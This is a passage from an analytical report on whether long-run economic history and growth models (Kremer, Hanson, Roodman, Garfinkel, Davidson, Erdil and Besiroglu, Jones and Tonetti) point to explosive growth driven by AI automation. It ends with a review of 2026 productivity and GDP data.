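| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

For more than three decades, the formula's population predictions were, if anything, too low. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms finds in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the singularity.

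The break from the formula was visible in the growth rate about a quarter of a century before it was visible in the population total. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula requires a rate that keeps rising, from 1.7% in 1968 to 3% in 1994. In 1994 it therefore gave almost exactly the right population but about twice the right growth rate.

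According to Cohen, the failure occurred because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. In earlier centuries, better farming mostly led to more people. In the twentieth century, families in most of the world became smaller as they became richer, and economic growth increasingly went into higher living standards.

Even without that change, the formula would have failed well before 2026. It requires the world's population to be growing by 4% a year by 2002, slightly faster than Kenya's grew around 1980, and Kenya had one of the fastest-growing populations of the twentieth century. Output has no such biological limit, which is one reason the formula's failure doesn't rule out hyperbolic economic growth.

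### Kremer's million years of population

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave von Foerster's pattern an economic explanation and extended it back to 1 million BC. A larger population comes up with more inventions, which everyone can use at once, and for most of history each gain in food production allowed the population to grow until living standards were back where they started. With $P$ for population and $c$ for a constant, these assumptions lead to

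$$\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt} = cP$$

Kremer took the population figures from earlier sources. The table uses the versions that Jones and DeLong (1998) reproduce, and gives the average growth rate for each period, calculated from those figures.

| Period | Population at start and end | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 10,000 BC | 125,000 to 4 million | 0.0004% | 200,000 years |
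| 10,000 to 5000 BC | 4 to 5 million | 0.004% | 16,000 years |
| 5000 to 1000 BC | 5 to 50 million | 0.06% | 1,200 years |
| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 50 to 170 million | 0.12% | 570 years |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 170 to 265 million | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 to 425 million | 0.09% | 730 years |
| 1500 to 1750 | 425 to 720 million | 0.21% | 330 years |
| 1750 to 1850 | 720 million to 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 140 years |
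| 1850 to 1950 | 1.2 to 2.5 billion | 0.7% | 90 years |

Growth speeds up about 2,000-fold from the first row to the last. DeLong reports Kremer's finding that growth stayed roughly proportional to population until 1950. The main exception is the first millennium AD. Population was more than twice as large as in the millennium before, so growth should have more than doubled, but it fell by almost two thirds. Either growth can deviate very far from Kremer's rule for a thousand years, or some of these figures are wrong.

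Kremer's other evidence doesn't depend on a long series of estimates. At the end of the last Ice Age, rising seas cut several inhabited regions off from one another for about 10,000 years. If more people produce more inventions, the largest region should have developed the most technology and ended up with the densest population.

That is roughly what Kremer found for the period around 1500, when European voyages began to reconnect the regions. Europe, Asia and Africa together had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Tasmania's density is uncertain but was also very low, and the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

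This ranking holds even if the population estimates are far off. Kremer used a figure of 14 million for the Americas, and some later estimates are around 60 million. The higher figure would raise the density there to 1.6 people per square kilometre, still only a third of the figure for Europe, Asia and Africa. However, the comparison covers only five regions, and they differed in other ways: Eurasia had more wild plants and animals suitable for farming, and most of Australia is dry. The comparison is also weak evidence about the shape of growth over time, since larger regions would rank higher even if doubling a population raised its rate of invention by only 20%.

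Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* describes Kremer's view of history as one of slow, haphazard progress in which take-off was always imminent. On that view, the Industrial Revolution needs no special cause, because growth had been speeding up all along.

### Hanson's separate eras

The economist Robin Hanson instead fitted the record with a few periods of steady growth. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), he used DeLong's series for world output, which combines Kremer's population figures with Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person, which begin in 1820. Hanson adjusted the prehistoric part of the series and found that three exponentials could describe about two million years of it.

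| Era | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

Hanson combines the outputs of the hunting, farming and industry eras in one formula and estimates how well one can replace another. The estimates suggest that farming replaced hunting, while industry and farming complemented each other, which made the Industrial Revolution a smoother transition than the move to farming. In this model, today's economy is still a mixture of farming and industry, so it has not yet reached industry's 6.3-year doubling time. World output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each era.

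The paper concludes that the record "weakly suggests" a new era within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days. Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Dividing 6.3 years by these ratios gives 9 days and 16 days. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an early announcement of the work, put the current doubling time at 15 years. It forecast a new era within about 50 years, with a doubling time of between one month and four years. Any such range is largely a guess, because there are only two past transitions to learn from.

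The starting date is no more certain, because "a few hundred" could mean 200 or 500. Output has grown about 100-fold since 1820. If it doubles every 19 years, as it did between 2000 and 2019, the industrial era's increase would reach 200-fold in 2038 and 500-fold in about 2063.

Hanson's model of steady growth within each era does not clearly fit the past century better than Kremer's ever-rising rate. Its doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11.6% a year, far more than the world economy has ever reached, and if growth were still rising towards that rate, it should not have slowed after 1973. The model also doesn't explain why a new era should begin. But Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that if growth did come in separate eras, we have to ask whether a still faster one is possible. Rejecting Kremer's smooth curve therefore doesn't imply that growth will stay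 at today's rate.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman went back to continuous acceleration. He used GWP because it seemed to indicate the capacity to innovate better than population does. His series begins in 10,000 BCE because earlier figures are even more conjectural.

Roodman first modeled GWP as a hyperbola without randomness. He plotted the logarithm of GWP against the logarithm of the years left until 2047, and the points lay close to a straight line. Its slope implies an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.56, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. If the line continued, GWP would reach $500 trillion in 2037, ten times its 2007 level, and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

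A smooth curve leaves out wars, plagues and lucky inventions. Roodman added them as random shocks whose effects persist, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk for technology costs. Such a model also better handles the uneven gaps between data points, which range from 5,000 years between the first two to only nine between the last two. Roodman also hoped randomness would make infinite output possible instead of inevitable.

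In this report's notation, the model has the form

$$\frac{dx}{x} = (a x^{\varepsilon} + d)\,dt + s\,x^{\varepsilon/2}\,dW$$

where $x$ is GWP and $dW$ is a random shock with an average of zero. The term $ax^{\varepsilon}$ is the hyperbolic part. The constant $d$ adds or subtracts a fixed growth rate, and $s$ sets the size of the shocks. Because the shocks are multiplied by $x^{\varepsilon/2}$, they get larger in percentage terms as the economy grows.

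Roodman fitted the model by maximum likelihood. Given GWP at one date, the model assigns a probability to every possible value at the next. He chose the values of the four constants that make the whole observed sequence most probable.

Roodman then simulated 10,000 alternative histories from 10,000 BCE onwards. They varied enormously. In a smaller batch of 20, one economy exploded before 3000 BCE and others still had not by 5000 CE. The actual series stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, so the model describes the general course of history well.

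The model still has a singularity with randomness included. For histories that start in 10,000 BCE, the median date of explosion is 1527, and the chance that output never explodes is one in 100 million. For paths that start from actual GWP in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range accounts for random shocks and uncertainty about the four constants, but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong form, which is the main point in dispute.

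### What the model got wrong

Roodman also tested whether earlier data could have predicted later growth. For each date, Roodman fitted the model only to the data before it, simulated many paths up to that date, and checked where actual GWP fell among them. If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles in no particular order.

They were not. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths that started in 1700, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though each new fit included the growth up to the previous date. If the 14 results were independent, the chance of three in a row above the 90th percentile would be about 1%. By contrast, all four results since 1990 were low.

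An economy that made one large jump would produce this pattern. A model fitted to data from before the jump underestimates growth during it, and a model fitted to data that includes the jump overestimates growth afterwards. Roodman accepts that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his model predicts. The steadiness is a separate problem, because the model predicts larger percentage swings in a larger economy.

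Recent growth has fallen short of the hyperbolic path. On a hyperbola with a singularity at $t^*$, the growth rate at time $t$ is $1/(\varepsilon(t^* - t))$. With $\varepsilon = 0.56$ and a singularity in 2047, growth should have been about 6.4% a year in 2019, but it had averaged 3.7% since 2000. The gap has widened since then. A hyperbola that starts from actual GWP in 2019 and reaches infinity in 2047 passes through roughly $120 trillion in 2026, with growth of 8.5% a year. Growth of about 3% a year since 2019 would put actual GWP near $90 trillion that year.

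This doesn't refute the random version, in which a few slow decades can postpone the explosion. Roodman notes that some other slowdowns in history ended in bursts of innovation. But a model with persistent shocks is consistent with long periods of slow growth, so support for it has to come from the older data.

### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) questions the older data. Garfinkel examined whether the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He concluded that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued a much older trend.

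Many of the ancient figures have little evidence behind them. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman quotes the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many researchers use, as saying that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Agreement between sources is weak evidence of accuracy, because they often copy each other. DeLong warns, in a version of his paper on the Equitable Growth site, that estimates are not necessarily correct just because they are similar. Some estimates are also based on theories of population growth, so using them to test such theories is partly circular.

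A modest error in one population estimate can make the acceleration disappear. In Kremer's figures, population grew 2.5-fold between AD 1 and 1500. At that rate, it would have risen about 450-fold over the previous 10,000 years, but in his estimates it rose only 43-fold, so growth seems to have sped up. If the population in AD 1 was instead 255 million, 50% more than the usual figure of 170 million, the later growth rate would imply a 30-fold increase over the earlier period. The revised increase over that period would be 64-fold, which means growth would have slowed down.

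Garfinkel also fitted the formula

$$\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt} = aP^{b}$$

to the population figures up to 1700. With $b = 0$ growth is exponential, and with $b = 1$ it follows Kremer's rule. The confidence interval for $b$ ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth and excludes Kremer's rule. This is weaker evidence against Kremer than it seems, because errors in the population figures push $b$ downwards. If an estimate is too high, growth from that date onwards looks too slow, so large populations appear to grow slowly. Garfinkel himself says the data are too poor for the result to matter much.

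Garfinkel looked for better evidence in archaeology, where researchers use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough guide to population. These records often show bursts of growth, which the researchers attribute to the start of intensive farming. Garfinkel considered the records weakly inconsistent with steady acceleration, but thought there was about a one-in-three chance that they contain almost no information on the question.

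His alternative explanation is a one-time transition. Before 1700, most people farmed, and nearly all their energy came from plants, animals and wind. Few could read, and organised research hardly existed. Several of these conditions changed within a few centuries, which may have raised growth to a new level. Crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, probably added a surge of population growth after 1500 that had little to do with any general law.

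### The replies of Christiano and Roodman

In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, provisionally accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. He thought this removed only one piece of evidence, because growth after 1500 clearly accelerated and the data for that period are better. He also objected that a model with three separate exponentials has more adjustable constants than Roodman's, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. The many differences Garfinkel described between farming and industrial societies did not persuade him, since seven factors that change at different times would produce gradual acceleration.

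Garfinkel replied that we should expect acceleration after 1500 if a single transition took several centuries and spread from country to country. Suppose, for example, that 5% of the world economy switches to growth of 2.5% a year while the other 95% keeps growing at 0.2%. World growth is 0.3% a year at first, 1.0% after a century and 2.1% after two, and it eventually levels off at 2.5%. The total looks super-exponential for the first 200 years, even though no region has sped up since the switch.

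In this example, only later data can distinguish the one-off transition from continuing acceleration, much as with a kink in AI data. World growth since the mid-twentieth century fits the one-off transition better. Christiano acknowledges that the recent stagnation fits poorly with continuous acceleration, but adds that Hanson's model of growth eras doesn't predict it either.

Roodman agreed that with such bad data, elaborate statistics aren't obviously better than informal argument. But he objected to comparing curves without saying what kind of errors one expects. If the errors can take any form, an S-curve, a hyperbola and an arbitrary zigzag will all "fit" the population record. This criticism applies to many claims on both sides, including those based on the straight line that makes the hyperbola look so convincing. Roodman's own model does specify its errors, so he could test it and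 find that the nineteenth century and the period since 1990 don't match it.

### Which claims survive bad data

Errors in ancient population estimates have little effect on average growth rates over very long periods. If the true population in 10,000 BC was ten times higher or lower than Kremer's figure of 4 million, average population growth from then until 1500 would still be between 0.02% and 0.06% a year. Growth in the twentieth century was more than 1% a year, and no plausible error in the ancient estimates could remove that difference.

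The earlier speed-up, around the start of farming, also remains after allowing for the same tenfold error, because growth over the preceding million years would average less than 0.001% a year. We can tell from these averages that growth was much faster in later eras, but not whether the change was smooth. We would need to compare growth rates from one millennium to the next, and an error of 50% is enough to reverse the result of that comparison.

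Evidence from the separated regions supports Kremer's link between population and technology, and it doesn't depend on the disputed series. There is little reliable evidence for the stronger claim that growth rose in exact proportion to population for thousands of years.

The projected dates are the least secure. For hyperbolic growth, the time until the singularity is $1/(\varepsilon g)$, where $g$ is the current growth rate. The table uses this formula with the 2019 growth rate of 3.7% a year.

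| Value of $\varepsilon$ | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|
| 1 (Kremer's rule) | 2046 |
| 0.56 (Roodman's line) | 2067 |
| 0.5 (top of Garfinkel's range) | 2073 |
| 0.2 | 2154 |
| 0 or less | never |

Even with Roodman's $\varepsilon$, starting from the growth rate of recent decades puts the date 20 years after 2047. Garfinkel's interval includes every row from 0.5 down, and errors in the data could easily make the true range wider.

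Christiano does not rely on any of these dates. He thinks the long record leaves open whether growth will soon take off ("maybe, maybe not"), but he considers even that an important correction for people who assume the future will resemble the recent past. Garfinkel thinks economic history gives less reason to expect an explosion than people in this debate had supposed, though he considers smooth acceleration and a single transition about equally plausible.

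## The argument from economic history to rapid change through AI

Extrapolating from past output is a weak way to predict explosive growth. In a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson puts the world economy's growth at 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the time had shrunk by the same proportion again, the third rise would have taken about 40 years, and the world economy would have grown by 30% a year in the 1940s.

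Davidson makes a better argument by giving a cause for the acceleration and a reason why it stopped. It has five premises:

1. World economic growth accelerated greatly in the past.
2. The ideas feedback loop caused this. New ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people found more ideas.
3. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Growth then stopped accelerating.
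4. AI that could replace human workers would restore the loop, because an economy can turn extra output into extra AI systems.
5. Nothing else would hold growth back before it passed 30% a year.

If all five are true, AI that can replace workers will cause explosive growth. The argument doesn't show whether or when such AI will exist.

The simple argument, which extrapolates the curve, relies only on premise 1 and the assumption that whatever drove growth upwards is still at work. Premise 3 contradicts that assumption, so people who accept the full argument should reject the simple one.

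### An equation for new ideas

Growth economists often describe the discovery of ideas with the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cL^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ the number of researchers and $c$ a constant. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\phi$ is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if people find the easy ideas first.

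Start with a world in which the number of researchers rises in proportion to technology, so that $L = kA$. Substituting this and dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate of technology:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = ck^{\lambda}A^{\lambda+\phi-1}$$

If $\lambda + \phi > 1$, the growth rate rises as technology improves, and growth is hyperbolic with $\varepsilon = \lambda + \phi - 1$.

Now let the number of researchers grow at a fixed rate $n$, whatever happens to technology. Write $g$ for the growth rate of technology, which equals $cL^{\lambda}A^{\phi-1}$. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

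$$\frac{1}{g}\frac{dg}{dt} = \lambda n - (1-\phi)g$$

As long as $\phi$ is below 1, $g$ rises when it is low and falls when it is high. It settles where the two terms cancel:

$$g^* = \frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi}$$

The same equation can therefore produce accelerating growth before about 1880, when better technology led to more people, and steady growth afterwards.

The modern figures fit fairly well. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity halves every 13 years, so steady progress needs twice as many researchers every 13 years, which makes $n$ about 5.3% a year. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, take $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = -2$ from the same work. With these values, technology should improve by 5.3%/3, or about 1.8% a year, close to the 2% growth in American income per person. This is not an independent test, because the estimate of $\phi$ comes from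 the same period. If the number of researchers grew by only 1% a year, progress would eventually slow to 0.3%. For this reason, Davidson expects growth to slow this century unless AI prevents it.

But with $\phi = -2$, the sum $\lambda + \phi$ is −1, far below the threshold for acceleration. Growth can still accelerate if population grows faster than technology. If $L$ rises as the power $m$ of $A$, the condition becomes $m\lambda + \phi > 1$, so $m$ must exceed 3. In a simple farming economy at subsistence, $m$ is 1 divided by land's share of output. A land share of one third gives $m = 3$, which is borderline, while a share of one tenth gives $m = 10$. So premise 2 is less secure than it looks if ideas were always as hard to find as they are now, though they may have been easier to find in 1400.

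### Three routes to 30% growth

AI workers could multiply much faster than people ever did. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes three ways this could push economic growth above 30% a year.

The first restores the ideas feedback loop. Let output be $Y = AK^{\beta}$, where $K$ is the stock of all machines, including AI workers. If $\beta = 1$, twice as many machines produce twice as much, as one would expect from building a copy of every factory. The economy spends part of its output on machines and part on research. In the notation used above, growth accelerates if

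$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} + \beta > 1$$

(Erdil and Besiroglu define $\phi$ differently, but the condition is the same.) The first term is about 0.32 on Bloom and colleagues' estimates, so any $\beta$ above 0.68 meets the condition. Acceleration is much easier here than when the number of researchers only keeps pace with technology. With $\beta = 1$ and a fixed share of output going into machines, the number of machines grows at a rate proportional to $A$, so every improvement in technology makes the AI workforce grow faster.

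The second route needs no new ideas at all. If AI workers are cheap enough, an economy can keep adding them quickly with today's technology. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth passes 30% a year if an AI system equivalent to one worker costs less than

$$\$150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

where $s$ is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimated the cost at about $15,000, from 2023 hardware prices and a guess that the human brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. A saving rate of 20% would then be sufficient, which is ordinary for a Western country. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. At the rate hardware prices were falling, a tenfold price cut would take about eight years. This route leads to very fast exponential growth, though not to super-exponential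 growth.

The third route is a one-off jump in output. Even if AI can't do everything, it could make output many times larger by taking over most tasks. If that happened within a few years, growth would be explosive while it lasted. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this route least because it assumes almost unlimited AI labour, and they estimated that all the computing hardware of 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

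They consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do most or all human tasks, and think any estimate below 20% is unreasonably low. Davidson puts the chance at more than one in three on the same condition, multiplies it by a chance of more than 30% that such AI arrives in time, and concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is more than 10% likely. The 30% estimate dates from 2021, and someone who now considers such AI almost certain this century would get at least one in three from the same reasoning.

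### Steady growth through electricity and computers

Many economists instead extrapolate the steady 2% growth in American income per person, which none of the great inventions of the past 150 years changed for long. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises the Stanford economist Charles Jones's argument that electricity, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet may all have been needed just to keep growth at 2%. Desktop computers are now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but their owners' productivity has not risen in proportion.

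This is strong evidence against expecting every important technology to speed up growth. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this evidence for technologies in general, including fusion power, but make an exception for AI because labour is the one major input that an economy can't increase by reinvesting its output. Electric motors and computers made workers more productive, but the economy still needed workers, whose numbers grew slowly. If AI remains a tool of this kind, the record of 2% growth is the right guide, and premise 4 doesn't apply.

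The economists in the survey that Davidson cites were confident in the standard view. Their average forecast for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and each gave at least a 90% chance that it would stay below 5%. However, the survey provided growth rates only for 1900–2000 and included no questions about AI. The economists also rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10.

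There is more doubt about why growth stopped accelerating. Perhaps ideas suddenly became much harder to find in the twentieth century, in which case AI workers might not bring the acceleration back. Davidson replies that, in several growth models, growth would have accelerated despite the observed decline in research productivity if population had kept rising with output. Garfinkel's account of a single transition around the Industrial Revolution is a more serious alternative. If it is right, the feedback loop may have had little to do with early growth, and premises 2 and 3 are wrong.

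Even then, AI could cause explosive growth. Models designed only to explain growth since 1900 also predict it when economists assume that machines can replace workers. Premises 4 and 5 can therefore be defended without the history, so the dispute over ancient population figures matters less than it first seems. The history mainly offers some evidence that the loop can work in practice.

### Exact parameter values

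The economist Samuel Hammond objects that the equations are too fragile to rely on. With technology fixed, the model $Y = AK^{\beta}$ gives steady growth forever only if $\beta$ is exactly 1. If it is slightly lower, each new machine adds less than the one before, and growth fades. If it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Erdil and Besiroglu avoid this problem by adding the 0.32 from research, but Hammond expects that contribution to shrink towards zero.

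If the returns to research are 0.32, growth accelerates for any $\beta$ above 0.68. If those returns halved, $\beta$ would have to exceed 0.84. If they vanished, it would have to exceed 1, and Hammond's objection would succeed. Acceleration in these models therefore doesn't require one exact value of $\beta$, but it does require research to keep yielding returns at levels of technology far beyond any that economists have measured.

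Forecasts of steady growth have the same problem, and it is usually worse. In the ideas equation with a constant number of researchers, technology grows exponentially only if $\phi$ is exactly 1. Models usually avoid this condition by assuming that the number of researchers grows exponentially forever, which Davidson considers unrealistic because the United Nations projects much slower population growth. He discusses one exception, a model in which new firms keep dividing up the research effort, which prevents acceleration. But this model implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population, whereas many markets have become more concentrated.

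Hammond expects AI to produce a series of S-curves that add up to a temporary period of faster growth, and finds it hard to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. Even a temporary period of faster growth would be a large break with the past century.

### Weak links

A more specific objection to premise 5 is that some tasks may resist automation and would then limit output however good AI became at the rest. The economist William Baumol noticed that sectors where productivity hardly rises take a growing share of spending because everything else gets cheaper, a pattern called Baumol's cost disease. Jones compares tasks that resist automation to the weak links of a chain, or to the rubber O-rings whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

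The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If machines did a share $s$ of the economy's work in unlimited amounts, and nothing else changed, output would rise by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

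Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the economy only about 1% larger. All cognitive work together is about a third of the economy, and an unlimited supply of it would make the economy less than a fifth larger.

Those figures leave out what happens to the people and equipment that the machines replace. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that the displaced people and equipment move to the remaining tasks and are as productive there as those already doing them. This multiplies output by a further $1/(1-s)$. The table compares the two assumptions, with $\sigma = 0.3$ in both.

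| Share of work that machines do without limit | Output if nothing moves | Output if people and equipment move |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | up 0.9% | up 2.9% |
| 33% (all cognitive work) | up 19% | up 78% |
| 90% | 2.7 times as large | 27 times as large |
| 99% | 7.2 times as large | 720 times as large |

The truth is probably somewhere between workers moving freely between jobs and not moving at all, since a displaced programmer can't quickly become a good electrician or nurse. But the difference between the two cases is large enough to decide the argument. If automation went from zero to 90% within 12 years, growth would average more than 30% a year with free movement and less than 9% without it.

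Several papers propose a weak link that might last. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that people will still have to check what AI does, even if it carries out 99% of the work. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), physical tasks keep human labour essential. A permanent weak link would rule out infinite output, but output could first grow 720-fold (last row of the table), which is enough for 25 years of growth at 30% a year.

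Jones and Tonetti also simulated automation speeding up both production and research. In one version, machines improve as fast as they have across American business since 1950, and growth rises slowly, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth is close to 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

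The slow version comes surprisingly close to an explosion. Jones and Tonetti combine the returns to research, the pace of machine improvement and the weak links into one number, $\Phi$. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, with a population growing at rate $n$, growth eventually settles at

$$\frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi}$$

Their value of 0.95 gives growth of 19% a year in the very long run, while 0.8 would give 4%. Hammond's complaint that the results are sensitive to the parameters applies to these long-run figures. It matters less for the next few decades, because their three scenarios for the slow version, including one that ends in an explosion, are almost identical for 75 years.

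Critics mostly dispute the assumptions about AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) points out that the model improves all tasks through one general stock of ideas, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the weak links. The model also has no separate category of digital workers, whose numbers could grow quickly. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

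*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) replies to the weak-links argument with a formal model in which data from one task help to automate others. Growth in the model explodes in finite time even when every task is essential, but this result requires data to be useful across tasks. If data from office work help little with plumbing, a few industries could automate quickly while most of the economy still depended on people.

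Jones does not claim that weak links make acceleration impossible. In Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he argues that the large gains have to wait until machines take over the vast majority of the weak links. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the speed of automation, and Jones and Tonetti's model gives a rough conversion. When capital's share of income is steady, automation contributes

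$$\frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

to the growth rate, where $x$ is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. They put $x$ at about 1.7% in American business since 1950, which implies a contribution of 2.4% a year. To reach 30%, machines would have to take over about a fifth of the remaining tasks every year, more than ten times as fast as before. The historical figure is very rough, because Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when.

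### Energy, land and regulation

Finite resources are also an objection to premise 5, but they mainly limit how long explosive growth could last. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and that buildings and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. If output needed land and energy in fixed proportions, it could still grow about 67-fold before land ran out, which would take about 16 years at 30% a year.

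These figures account for the total amount of each resource but not for the time it takes to build power stations and factories. China shows that a large economy can grow by about 10% a year for decades, and by about 15% in some years. Hammond objects that China was catching up from a much lower level, largely with technology that already existed elsewhere. Davidson gives less than a 50% chance that some limit of this kind would prevent 30% growth, but admits having spent very little time on the question.

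Regulation could stop growth earlier than physics would. Governments can restrict large training runs, or create weak links by requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Such rules would have to hold almost everywhere for decades, since a single country that allowed full automation could grow explosively on its own. Erdil and Besiroglu compare this with Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints until Parliament abandoned the policy in the 1840s. The comparison is imperfect because a leading AI system needs enormous data centres, which are harder to smuggle than blueprints.

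Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how likely each of these and other objections is to prevent explosive growth, given AI that can replace most workers.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | The rewards for allowing it are enormous |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% | Output could grow a great deal first |
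| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% | The last tasks bring the largest gains |
| AI is too unreliable to use widely | 10–33% | It would have to leave a large share of tasks to people |
| Research becomes harder than expected | 1–10% | Cheap AI workers could raise output without new ideas |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% | The preference would have to cover much of the economy |
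| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace workers in general |
| Physical laws limit output | 1–10% | The economy is very far from those limits |

They also discuss a ninth objection, that official statistics would miss the growth, but this would not prevent the growth itself.

If the eight objections in the table were independent, the chance that none of them succeeded would be between 13% and 63%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the actual chance is higher, because AI good enough to overcome one obstacle would probably help with the others. That is plausible for shortages and slow automation but less convincing for regulation, since more powerful AI might frighten governments into stricter rules.

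### Economic growth in 2026

The rapid growth that this argument predicts is not visible yet. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.4% in the third. AI contributed to growth in both quarters, but mostly because companies were building data centres.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports roughly three quarters of what the extra money buys and imports don't count towards its GDP. Including the effect of the boom's rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman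 warns that these estimates come from one model.

By contrast, Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reports Furman's earlier calculation that the American economy would barely have grown in early 2025 without investment in information technology. That calculation only subtracted the investment from GDP. The 2026 estimate also accounts for imports and for the higher interest rates that the boom caused, which held back other spending such as home building.

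Both calculations are about demand, whereas the explosive-growth argument is about what an economy can produce. Furman sees a small gain in productivity from AI, and calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, also found small effects on productivity and employment. The staff think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and most firms still use AI little or not at all.

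The rise in productivity may overstate the gain in efficiency. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour rose by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. But total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and equipment can't explain, rose by only 0.07% after an adjustment for how intensively firms used their workers and machines.

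Low growth counts against forecasts that growth would have risen by now. In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, income per person initially grows by 4.2% a year, and its growth rate passes 6% by 2030. The United States is already behind that path. In 2021, Davidson noted that economic data showed no sign of acceleration and took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about 20 years. The figures for 2026 give little reason to drop that doubt.

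They are much weaker evidence against the conditional claim, because AI has not yet replaced most workers. Weak links also delay the gains, so an economy on its way to explosive growth could look fairly ordinary for decades. Suppose machines take over 2% of the original tasks each year, $\sigma = 0.3$, and people can move to other work. Automation then adds about 3 percentage points to annual growth at the start, 6 when half the tasks are left to people, and 29 when a tenth are left.

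A slow start is therefore compatible with both views, which makes GDP a poor early test. The fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year should change sooner, and so should investment. The second route to 30% growth requires an economy to invest about a fifth of its output, much of it in AI workers, while Furman puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP. Growth of 2–3% would count heavily against premise 5 if it continued for years after AI could do most jobs, including physical ones, more cheaply than people.

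## Whether AI-driven research makes AI progress accelerate

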